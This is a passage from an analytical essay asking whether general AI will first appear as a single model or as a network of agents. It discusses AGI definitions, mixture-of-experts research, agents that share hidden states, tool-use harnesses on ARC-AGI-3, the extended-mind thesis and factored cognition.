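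The same test helps with networks that hire people. Help with physical work shouldn't count against a network, since most of these definitions concern cognitive tasks. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes a small San Francisco shop run by an AI. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Staff did the physical work, so these were failures of judgement, which was the AI's own part of the job.

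Cognitive help is different because even narrow jobs can add up. On the Hendrycks scale, a network that scored 100 but paid people to do all its visual reasoning, which is worth 2 points, would score 98 on its own. If it paid people for fifty such skills, each worth 2 points, it would score 0 on its own, even though each job would be narrow. So a limit on human help has to apply to the total, and the fair score for a network is the one it gets without the people.

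### Conditions that narrow the definition

The hard cases suggest five conditions: autonomy from humans, a limit on cost, a limit on time, the ability to learn, and transfer between domains.

Requiring autonomy from humans excludes corporations and humanity as a whole, because people may set the task but may not supply any of the thinking. This is stricter than what we expect of people, since an accountant can ask a lawyer a legal question without seeming less intelligent. However, the accountant gets no credit for knowing the law, and an accountant who needed help with every question would not be considered competent.

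A limit on cost excludes systems that succeed by brute force, such as one that generates every possible answer until a checker accepts one. The limit might be what a person would charge for the same work. But *From AGI to ASI* conservatively estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload drops at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a network that could do any human task for a thousand times a person's wage would meet the limit in about five years without learning anything new, and it seems odd to say that it became intelligent because computing got cheaper.

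Much the same is true of speed. Without a time limit, a person with a library could eventually answer almost any factual question, and a network could spend a year passing messages to solve a puzzle that takes a child a minute. But a slow thinker can be as general as a fast one, so GPT-5's loss of 7 of the 10 points for speed is little evidence of how wide a range of problems it could solve.

A definition that requires learning excludes a fixed collection of specialist models that fails at every new kind of task. It can be hard to tell whether a network has learned. If it notices a failure, trains a new specialist and keeps it, the network has learned, but if a company notices the failure and installs the specialist, the company's engineers did the learning. Human amnesia raises a more basic objection to requiring learning. Some people with brain injuries can no longer form lasting memories,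 yet they can converse, reason and solve unfamiliar problems, and it would be strange to deny that they have general intelligence. Perhaps a definition should require learning within a task and count lasting learning as one ability among many. The definition of Hendrycks and colleagues is stricter, since a system that cannot form lasting memories cannot earn the last 10 points.

Transfer means that what a system knows in one domain helps it in another. Legg and Hutter note that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. A directory of isolated experts has the same defect. One objection to requiring transfer is that it describes how a system gets its results, which performance-based definitions leave open. Human abilities are also more separable than they look. Musser points out in *AI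 labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that people who lose language through brain damage may still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. It is probably enough to include unfamiliar and mixed tasks in the test, whether the network passes them by transfer or by some other means.

Autonomy seems essential to a definition of general AI, and the choice of tasks can cover learning and transfer. Cost and speed are better reported alongside the result than built into the definition, because otherwise a price cut or a faster chip could determine whether a single model or a network came first. The same conditions have to apply to both. A single model with notes, search and a carefully adapted harness is also a system with several parts. 吴 interprets the lower of GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores as closer to the ability of the model, and the higher one as the ability of an optimised system.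 If a network's shared memory counts as part of the system, the adapter used to get the higher score should too.

### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in *The New Stack* on the GPT-6 Astra press briefing of 3 September 2026. According to that report, Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". An earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had depended on the term. Huxiu reports that a fixed period has replaced the trigger, so a declaration now has fewer legal consequences and is easier to make.

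When Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI and a co-author of the Hendrycks definition, said Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus prefers a list of ten demanding tasks that he drew up with Miles Brundage, where success in eight would be strong evidence of generality. The consultancy Forrester thinks some of these tasks are closer to superintelligence. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* applies the firm's August 2025 criteria: learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It finds that Astra builds tools well, learns only within a single session and is weak at collaboration, which is just enough for Forrester's lowest grade of AGI.

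The test results are compatible with both views. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which 吴 describes as closer to real office work. Huxiu reports that Astra could work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. ARC Prize said it did not claim that Astra was AGI. People who agree on every score can still disagree about what "AGI" means, so Huxiu is wrong to conclude from the continuing argument that AGI can't have arrived.

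Some of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that "We got AGI when we started to have language", because a model that has mastered language can take on an open-ended range of tasks, including ones it was never trained to do. He and Peter Norvig made a similar argument in 2023. If that breadth is enough, single models reached AGI years ago. But Agüera y Arcas has also written, with co-authors, that AGI may arrive through societies of agents. His two claims can both be true only if "AGI" means breadth in the first and a higher level of ability in the second.

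Others want more than breadth. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet, which is close to Chollet's standard of efficient learning. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, found that Astra did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. If the standard is one median person, doing what Goertzel can do, but faster, counts more for Astra than against it.

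It can also be unclear which system deserves the credit for a result. In the same month, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society notes that a stronger internal model found the proof and that Astra then formalised and checked it, so the achievement isn't evidence about Astra alone. A supporter of networks could credit the pair. But the result would support the patchwork hypothesis only if the stronger model couldn't have done all the work by itself, and it may have been able to formalise the proof too.

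Brockman, Huang, Forrester and Agüera y Arcas all have single models in mind when they say that AGI is here or nearly here, though Forrester adds that the model needs the right harness. Their thresholds may be too low, but anyone who sets a higher one also has to show that a network would reach it before the next single model does.

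## Where one modular neural network ends and a network of agents begins

Determining whether a network or a single model became general first requires telling the two apart. Their names are an unreliable guide, because many single models contain hundreds of components that engineers call experts, and many teams of agents are one model running under several prompts.

In 1962, the economist Herbert Simon studied a more general version of this problem, how complex systems divide into parts. He imagined a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, room walls that insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will nearly match after a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building will be at almost one temperature. Simon called such a system nearly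 decomposable. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the building's temperatures.

Let *r*(*i*, *j*) be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference. In a grid of these rates, with the cubicles listed room by room, the large values form square blocks along the diagonal, and every value outside the blocks is at most some small number ε. If ε is zero, the rooms are completely separate. As ε grows, treating them separately becomes less accurate, but no particular value marks the boundary. Simon thought organisations had the same structure, with departments as the rooms, because employees deal mostly with people in their own department.

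By this standard, two AI components are separate to the extent that each interacts more within itself than with the other. But only heat flows through Simon's building, while AI components can share weights, training, messages, memory or an owner. Some are also easier to replace than others. Each of these suggests a criterion for deciding whether components are separate.

### Six ways to be separate

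Separate weights matter because the weights hold most of what a model has learned, so copies of one model share its gaps. But models can share some weights and differ in the rest, as when a company adapts one base model separately for law and for medicine, so this criterion is a matter of degree too.

A training signal is the measure of error or success that training uses to adjust a network's weights. When one signal adjusts a whole network, its parts can come to depend on each other in ways nobody planned, whereas parts with separate signals have to be useful by themselves. But sharing a signal doesn't turn several agents into one, since a developer can train separate agents jointly on their team's results.

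A narrow channel between components is the closest equivalent of Simon's walls. With separate memory, each component can read things the others can't. If only one of two copies of a model has read a contract, only that copy can answer questions about it, so copies with identical weights can have different abilities for the length of a task.

Separate permissions or owners determine what each component may do and who is responsible for it. These are the main divisions between agents in an open network, but they are a poor indicator of ability.

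A component is replaceable if someone can swap it for another without rebuilding the rest. This is a good test of modularity, but it doesn't show that a component is an agent, since car tyres are replaceable too. The other five criteria also test only whether components are separate. A separate component is an agent only if it also has a goal, some memory and a means of acting.

### How much passes between components

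Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 can carry at most 17 bits, because 2^17 is 131,072. Inside the model, each layer passes on a hidden state, a list of numbers representing the token in context. A hidden state of 8,192 sixteen-bit values happens to occupy 131,072 bits, about 7,700 times as many as the token carries. On these figures, the boundaries between agents that exchange text limit the flow of information far more than the boundaries between a model's layers.

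The comparison exaggerates the difference. A message usually has many tokens, and a thousand of them can carry up to 17,000 bits. The size of a hidden state is also only an upper limit on the useful information in it. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that reasoning in hidden states can be 236 to 471 times as efficient as reasoning in text for three models of different sizes. The estimate rests on an assumption about how models represent concepts, and it is still far below 7,700.

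A narrow channel also fails to distinguish two agents from one model at two moments. When a model writes a long answer one token at a time, only the chosen token, at most 17 bits, has to pass from each step to the next, because the model can recompute all its internal states from the text so far. Its connection to its own past is therefore as narrow as its connection to another agent. It is still one model because it gets the same internal states back from the text, whereas a different model would produce different ones.

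A narrow channel can also carry strong influence. *Simon on complexity* (2013) objects that when causes have non-linear effects, small differences can grow into large ones, which makes it hard to separate one subsystem's influence from another's. In the earlier example of a financial report, the orchestrator could cancel all the work with a single word.

### Experts inside one model

A mixture-of-experts model replaces one large block in each layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. For a token with hidden state *x*, the router gives every expert a score and converts the scores into weights *g*ᵢ. Only the *k* experts with the highest scores run, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of their outputs, Σ *g*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*x*). Each layer has its own router and experts, so a token passes through a different set at every layer. The main benefit is that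 each token requires less computation. The model trained in *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, so only about 1 billion of its 14 billion parameters are active at a time.

Most of the evidence suggests that an "expert" in a modular network does not specialize in a subject such as medicine or law. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) took the 20 internal features that best predicted when the router would pick a given expert, and assigned each feature to one of about 50 groups by meaning. A subject specialist's features would all fall into one group, and random features would fall into about 17. In the two models they tested, the average was about 11. They suggest that unrelated topics can share an expert without interfering with each other because they rarely come up together, and that training pushes the router to use all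 experts equally, even when a batch of text covers only a few subjects.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) finds experts more coherent than that, but describes them as specialists in small operations, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Specialization also varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) found that 94 of 128 experts in one model had no clear preference between Hebrew and English, while more than half of the experts in another clearly preferred one of the two languages.

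Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked at individual neurons instead. For each subject, they picked the most important 6.25% of neurons in every layer. Two samples of text from the same subject shared 58–74% of these neurons, and samples from different subjects shared 15–24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance. So the models do have specialised parts, but these mostly don't follow the boundaries the engineers designed, and are spread over experts that also serve other subjects.

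Training can make the modules within a network more separate. Wang and colleagues made all the tokens in a document choose from one shared pool of experts, so that experts useful for the same kind of document would end up together. They then kept only the experts most relevant to a given subject. When they kept a quarter of the experts, accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 for a standard mixture-of-experts model. When they kept an eighth, it fell by 3 points, compared with 15.

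*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) went further by training the experts separately. Each data owner starts from the same public model, freezes it, and trains one new expert alongside it on private data. The owners can then merge their experts into one model without sharing the data, and anyone can later remove an expert. The merged model achieved an average relative improvement of 41% over the public one. On some tests, combining the private datasets helped even though no single one had, which is the kind of gain the patchwork hypothesis depends on. However, the researchers simulated the separate owners, and the result is still one model with one context. Its experts are separate components, but they have no goals or memories of their own, so they are not agents.

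### A model that calls itself

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method that keeps a long prompt outside the model, as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code to inspect the prompt, cuts it into pieces and calls itself on them. This let it handle inputs more than ten times as long as its context window. In the version described by *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), each call solves its part in a fresh context and returns only the answer to the caller.

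When a model calls itself recursively, the calls have separate memories and pass only limited information between them, but they share one set of weights. They resemble a person who does each part of a calculation on a new sheet of paper and copies the result onto the first. This separation clearly helps with long inputs. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reproduced the original experiments, which had allowed only one level of calls, and also tested deeper recursion. It found that the extra levels could make models issue redundant calls, slow down badly and break the required output format.

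### Agents that exchange hidden states

Agents can also pass hidden states directly instead of text. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), a small trained adapter rescales the sender's hidden states, which then become part of the receiver's input. LatentMAS, by Zou and colleagues, instead passes the key-value cache, which holds the intermediate results a model keeps for everything it has processed. Its planner, critic, refiner and solver work in turn, and only the solver writes text. Compared with single models and teams that use text, LatentMAS was up to 14.6% more accurate and about four times as fast.

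This is probably no longer a team. All four agents run on the same off-the-shelf model, and Zou and colleagues prove that each one produces the same output as if it had received its predecessors' outputs directly. One could describe the same computation as a single model thinking in four stages. In another version, the "specialists" in code, mathematics and science are also one model with different instructions. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) has a similar design, in which each agent inherits a memory, adds what it has read and thought, and passes on the whole memory.

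It's also unclear how much of the extra bandwidth these agents use. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested a relay of this kind by giving the receiver a message that the sender had produced for a different question. On one set of mathematics problems, the right message raised a small model's accuracy by 15 percentage points, but a message about the wrong problem still raised it by 8.3. More than half the gain didn't depend on the message being about the right problem. On an easier set, the wrong message lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, and the right one lowered it by about 1.

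The content of a hidden message matters more when the agents know different things. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) split the two facts needed to answer each question between two agents, so the message could carry information the receiver lacked. The receiver answered 80.8% of questions correctly with the right message, but only 46.8% with a message from another question.

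The patchwork hypothesis seems to face a trade-off between how easily agents can share hidden states and how much they gain from doing so. According to *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), hidden-state communication works best when agents share a model or have aligned internal representations, while text is better between organisations. The easiest agents to connect through hidden states are therefore copies of the same model, which add the least to each other's abilities. Researchers can train converters between different models, but they need access to the internals of both, which rival companies are unlikely to grant.

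### The cases compared

In the table, "yes" means the components are separate by that criterion. The last column shows whether the rest would keep working if someone replaced or removed one component.

| System | Weights | Training | Narrow channel | Memory | Permissions or owners | Replaceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mixture of experts | Partly | No | No | No | No | Poorly |
| Mixture of separately trained experts | Partly | Yes | No | No | Possibly | Yes |
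| Model that calls itself | No | No | Yes | Yes | Usually no | Yes |
| LatentMAS agents | No | No | No | No | Usually no | Only by a compatible model |
| Many copies exchanging text | No | No | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Firm of human employees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If brains count as weights and education as training, only the firm passes every test. Yet a firm can also be a group agent in List and Pettit's sense, so a system of many agents can also be a single agent.

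The separately trained experts in the mixture have learned different things but share one stream of work, while the copies in the swarm have learned the same things but work separately. Counting how many criteria each system meets would not settle which is more of a network, because the criteria matter for different reasons.

### Several voices in one model

A single model can also imitate a group. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which learned through trial and reward to write out their thinking before they answer. The researchers gave 8,262 problems to these models and to conventional ones, including the closest relative of each. They used another language model to detect signs of conversation in the written reasoning, such as asking and answering questions, changing perspective and disagreeing,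 a pattern they call a "society of thought". After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than its conventional relative's to contain questions followed by answers.

To test whether it improves the answers, they experimented on a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found an internal feature that is active when a speaker expresses surprise, as with "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. A typical puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Pushing the feature the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

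Strengthening the feature produced a large gain, much larger than strengthening randomly chosen features did. But suppressing it lowered accuracy by only about 3 points, even though every kind of conversational behaviour became rarer, so little of the model's original accuracy can have depended on those behaviours. Strengthening the feature also made the model check its results far more often. Some of the benefit may come from this checking, which a model can do without a society.

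Kim and colleagues also trained a small model by rewarding only correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy on the puzzles rose from near zero to about 58%, and it began to question and contradict itself more, although this was not rewarded. Models first trained on dialogues between several characters improved faster than models first trained on monologues. In one comparison, the dialogue model reached 38% after 40 steps and the monologue model reached 28%. A model without either kind of initial training eventually caught up with the dialogue model. The models had 3 billion parameters and the tasks were simple, so the result may not carry over to frontier models.

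*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, which shares two authors with the study, treats the study as evidence that intelligence is social even inside one model. Kim and colleagues are more careful and take no position on whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion.

The study supports the idea that the single-model path will come first. The voices share all their weights, training and context, and nobody can take one out and replace it. A voice that sounds like a chemist has no chemistry knowledge that the rest of the model lacks. If debate is one advantage of a group, a single model acquired it here through ordinary training, much as developers can distil several agents into one model. The study also gives networks some indirect support, because it suggests that organised disagreement is useful, and real groups can disagree too.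 But it didn't compare the simulated voices with a team of different models, whose members might also have supplied knowledge that the others lacked.

### Counting weights or counting processes

The simplest ways to count agents are by distinct sets of weights and by running processes, each with its own context. A thousand copies of one model are one agent by the first method and a thousand by the second. A mixture of separately trained experts runs as one process but contains several sets of weights that different owners could have trained.

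Whether a system is one model or a network can depend on whether we count running processes or separately trained sets of weights. If a thousand copies of a model together pass a test of general ability that a single copy fails, they are a network by the first count and one model with a lot of computing power by the second. If a hospital, a bank and a law firm each train an expert model, and the three are merged into a model that passes, the result is one model by the first count and a combination of several by the second. People could therefore agree on every fact about both systems and still classify them differently. The first case is likely to come up in practice, since swarms of copies have produced some of the most impressive results credited to AI teams.

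Counting by weights fits the patchwork hypothesis better, because Xu and colleagues' result suggested that copies add almost no complementary skill. Counting by processes makes more sense for someone who wants to know what AI can do by a certain date, since testing one copy would miss what the thousand copies can do together.

Forecasters therefore have to state their counting rule before the results come in. One way to apply the weights rule is to replace every member of a successful network with a copy of its strongest model, keep the same tools, memories and permissions, and rerun it. If the network still succeeds, models with different weights weren't needed.

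## What tool use adds, and whose ability it is

Rerunning a network with copies of one model can't show what the network's ordinary programs, such as a calculator or a search engine, contribute. If a model passes a test of general ability only when it uses these programs, the ability could belong to the model or to the model and programs together.

### How a model calls a tool

A language model only produces tokens, so its scaffold has to run any outside program for it. If a user asks for 48,317 × 9,264 and the model calls a calculator, the scaffold runs the calculator.

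1. The scaffold adds to the model's context a description of each available tool, with its name and the inputs it accepts.
2. The model writes a structured request that names the calculator, the operation and the two numbers, and then stops.
3. The scaffold recognises the request, runs the calculator and adds the result, 447,608,688, to the context.
4. The scaffold runs the model again on the longer text, and the model either answers the user or makes another request.

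The model never does the multiplication. It also keeps nothing from one run to the next except what the scaffold puts back into its context. This is why *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes a harness as turning a "stateless model" into a working agent. Long-term memory can work the same way, with one request saving a note to a file and a later one reading it.

A language model may be unreliable at long arithmetic, remembering last week's work or predicting the shape of a protein, but it can call tools that do these things well. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a network can bypass the "bottlenecks of any single architecture", such as limited context and limited access to tools, by sending each task to the agent with the right skill or tool. If the resulting system can do everything people can, the general ability belongs to the system as a whole.

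But tools are easy to share. If agent D can run code and agent B can't, someone can usually give B an interpreter the same day, and common formats such as the Model Context Protocol make that easier. Differences in tools therefore create lasting specialists only where an owner refuses access. Otherwise the argument shows that a model with tools can do more than a model without them, which supporters of the single-model path also expect.

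### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, offers the best recent comparisons because several groups have run the same models on it with different software around them. A completed level earns (*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15, where *h* is the number of actions in a human baseline and *a* is the number the AI took (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *PRO-LONG*). Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25% for the level. An AI can therefore score low by using more actions as well as by failing levels. If it finished every level with 19% more actions than the baseline, it would score about 70%.

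| Model | Simpler setup | Richer setup | What the richer setup added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Memory of its own reasoning |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | An adapter for Google's models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | Memory of its own reasoning, summaries of long histories |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | 41.2% | A complete log, searchable with code |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 100% | Memory, tools and a supervisor |

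The scores are comparable only within a row, and the last row isn't a controlled comparison either.

The scores for GPT-6.2 Astra come from ARC Prize, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the same gap and the similar one for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon. The adapted setup lets Astra carry its reasoning from one move to the next.

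OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which concerns the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, shows most clearly why this matters so much. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping messages, used compaction, which summarises a long history so that the model can continue from the summary. The score nearly tripled, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

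ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the same two changes in the adapter used for GPT-6 Astra, the model that preceded 6.2. It mentions no second model, and ARC Prize tested code tools separately. Whatever writes the summaries, a summary of Astra's own moves and thoughts adds no skill at the games. The gain didn't come from more computing either, since the best run with the adapter cost about $19,000 and the best standard run about $26,000. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, even "none", where it had scored 35.2% in the standard harness. If "none" means Astra did little private reasoning, there was little of it to keep, so a fuller history of the game probably helped too.

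Sources disagree about what to credit for GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents it as the model's score, while the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes it to the software. The headline goes too far, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with the same two settings. Sol played the public games and ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private ones, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap of about 60 points. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly, and we wouldn't credit their ability to play to whoever cured the forgetting. Still, ARC Prize believes a future AGI should manage under the standard conditions, where the model has to decide what to write down. Taking good notes is a skill too, and scores without the adapter are rising. The highest standard score in July 2026 was 30.2%, by Claude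 Opus 5, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Faisal gives the December leader, Claude Fable 5.2, 81.2%.

Fox and colleagues' system, PRO-LONG, adds something closer to an outside tool. It records everything the agent sees and does in a log, which the agent searches with code. When they gave GPT-5.5 the log and varied its tools, it scored 23.1% when it could only read files, 27.2% when it could also search them for patterns, 38.3% with the programming language Python, and 41.2% when it could also write and edit files. The same agent with all the tools but no log scored 24.0%, about the same as when it could only read the log. Most of the gain required both the log and the tools, so it makes little sense to divide the final score between them.

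They also compared PRO-LONG, which has no sub-agents, with harnesses that have them. One had an orchestrator and four sub-agents, named Explorer, Theorist, Tester and Solver, which shared a database of hypotheses. With Claude Opus 4.6, it scored 39.0% and PRO-LONG scored 42.4%. Another, with two sub-agents and a much longer prompt, scored 45.1% with GPT-5.5, compared with 41.2% for PRO-LONG, but used 5.8 times as many tokens. Scores vary a lot from run to run, and the other harnesses had only one run per game, so neither difference in score is good evidence that one harness is better. The results give no sign that the extra agents added an ability that a single agent with a good record of its past lacked.

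Claude Opus 5 is the only case in the table with another active component. NVIDIA ran it in a harness called AVO, in which a supervisor watches for stalled progress and can redirect the main agent. AVO solved all 183 levels of the public games. NVIDIA warns against treating the difference from ARC Prize's 30% as a measure of AVO's contribution, because the reasoning setting and the test conditions also differed. The supervisor was probably not essential, since VISTA, a harness without AVO's supervision, solved the same 183 levels with Opus 5, though it took 7,542 actions and AVO took 6,624.

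An open model can also do well with enough engineering around it. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) ran a compressed open model on a single graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard. The agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training.

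### The skill of using tools

Tools may advance the single-model path to general AI more than the network path, because using them well is a general skill. To use a protein-structure predictor, a system has to identify when a question depends on a protein's shape, find the right sequence, and treat the prediction as less reliable if it conflicts with an experiment. Using a search engine or a tax calculator requires similar skills. A model that has these skills across all the tasks people do is already close to general, and each new tool makes it more useful.

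This objection can be overstated. Many people who can't do long division can use a calculator, so using a tool can require much less ability than doing the same work without it. Some mistakes are also easy to catch, such as those that crash a program. The objection is strongest for open-ended work, where the hard part is deciding what to ask and whether to believe the answer.

The results from PRO-LONG fit the objection fairly well. Adding the log raised the scores of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 by similar amounts, between 15.7 and 21.0 percentage points, but it didn't make the models equal. With the same limit of 500 actions per game, Fable 5 scored 82.1% on the better of two runs, while GPT-5.5 scored 60.1% on the best of five. Most of the remaining difference came from the models, though they also ran in different coding agents.

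The models also wrote some of the most useful tools themselves. ARC Prize describes GPT-6 Astra playing a maze game with guards in PRO-LONG. Astra wrote four programs: one to find routes, one for the combat rules, one for moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. Python ran the programs quickly and exactly, but everything in them about the game came from Astra. ARC Prize still treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people it tested had no code interpreter or scratch pad. That is reasonable for a comparison with those people, but it doesn't make Python a second source of intelligence.

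The writer Gwern makes a broader version of the argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. In this essay, a "tool AI" is an AI that only answers questions, like a route planner, and leaves people to act on the answers. The term doesn't refer to the tools a model calls. An agent AI takes the actions itself. Gwern argues that agents will win commercially, because waiting for a person to approve each step slows a system down. The essay argues that agents will also be more intelligent, because the methods that teach a system to act in the world can also teach it which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem, and how to use tools such as outside software, databases and long-term memory.

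Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can always match a tool AI, assuming it has enough data to learn when to stop acting. An agent that only communicates is a tool AI, so an agent can do equally well where actions are useless and better where they help. The proof compares the same system with and without the ability to act. It doesn't show that one agent can match every specialist, since a language model doesn't learn to predict protein structures by ceasing to act. Gwern's argument therefore gives good reason to expect capable agents in charge of collections of passive tools, but much less reason to expect one agent to replace a network of agents, because they can all learn to use tools.

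### The extended mind

Supporters of networks could reply that looking for the ability inside the model is a mistake. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that human thinking extends beyond the head. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees mentally takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button takes about 0.3 seconds, and players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant did the rotation, we would call it part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the head.

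Their other famous example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. He looks up a museum's address in the notebook and walks there. They say he believed the museum was at that address before he looked, just as someone with a normal memory would have. They accept that an aid has to be reliably available, but a notebook or calculator that is always there when needed can meet that condition.

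A calculator easily meets the criteria of the extended-mind thesis, because multiplication in the head is plainly cognitive and a scaffold can make the calculator available on every run. The combined system can multiply, and it would be pedantic to call the model innumerate because it uses a calculator. But adding a calculator hardly turns a single model into a network, and the same is true of most files and logs. The thesis therefore supports the single-model path here, because it implies that a model's notes can count as its own memory.

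The protein-structure predictor is a harder case. Working out a protein's shape by thought alone would be impressive cognitive work, so the predictor passes the same test. But its skill comes from separate weights and training, and the language model may understand very little of how it gets its answer. Together, the two have a complementary ability, though not one that people have unaided. Since biologists use the predictor too, a fair comparison would give it to both the person and the AI.

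The thesis is not much use for deciding who has the ability when the tool is a second language model. Suppose a tiny program only forwards each question to GPT-6.2 Astra and returns the reply. The connection is reliable, and the program could answer nothing without Astra, so by Clark and Chalmers' reasoning the pair seems to form one cognitive system. That may be fair, but nobody would credit the program with Astra's intelligence. If the caller is instead a capable model with different strengths, each model could count the other as part of its own extended mind. The same network could then be described as two extended individuals or as one collective, and its abilities would be the same either way.

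Clark and Chalmers were mostly writing about people with passive aids, and their thesis is not about which kind of AI will come first. The answer to that still depends on what the two models can do together that neither could do alone with the same tools.

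## Whether large tasks can be divided among narrow workers

A network of agents that use tools well still needs a way to divide a large task into parts that its members can do. Tomašev and colleagues rely on such division when no agent has the skill a task requires. They write that the task "could be further decomposed or reframed", or that several agents could do it together. If this always worked, a large enough network of narrow agents could do any task.

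### Workers who see only one piece

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used the same idea as the basis of a proposal for training AI, in which a person would answer hard questions by splitting them up and passing the pieces to AI assistants. The nonprofit Ought, which had Christiano on its board, studied whether thinking can be divided this way, an approach it called factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a hypothetical case in which a person has 100 assistants, each assistant has another 100, and so on. After three rounds, there would be a million assistants at the bottom, each doing a small and mostly independent piece of work. Ought asked which tasks, if any, this arrangement still couldn't do.

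*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) precisely defines such a division for yes-or-no questions. Someone splits a question *x* into several subquestions. A fixed procedure, the aggregator, can reject the split. If it accepts, it must return the right answer to *x* whenever it receives the right answers to all the subquestions. For "Did all ten companies make a profit?", each subquestion covers one company, and the aggregator answers yes if it receives ten yeses. Splitting the subquestions again produces a tree. But a split that meets this definition can still be useless, because the subquestions may be as hard as the original.

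In 2018, Ought had 103 programmers work in relay on problems that need both mathematics and code. Each player had ten minutes and then handed the code and notes to someone who hadn't seen the problem. Some players spent their whole turn reading what others had written. The players started 40 problems and solved four. They averaged about 72 minutes per problem, and Ought thought one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. The longest relay had 41 players and failed at least partly because of a mistake in one line of code, which nobody found in their ten minutes. The players had little practice, so the relay might have improved, and Ought didn't run a proper comparison with people working alone.

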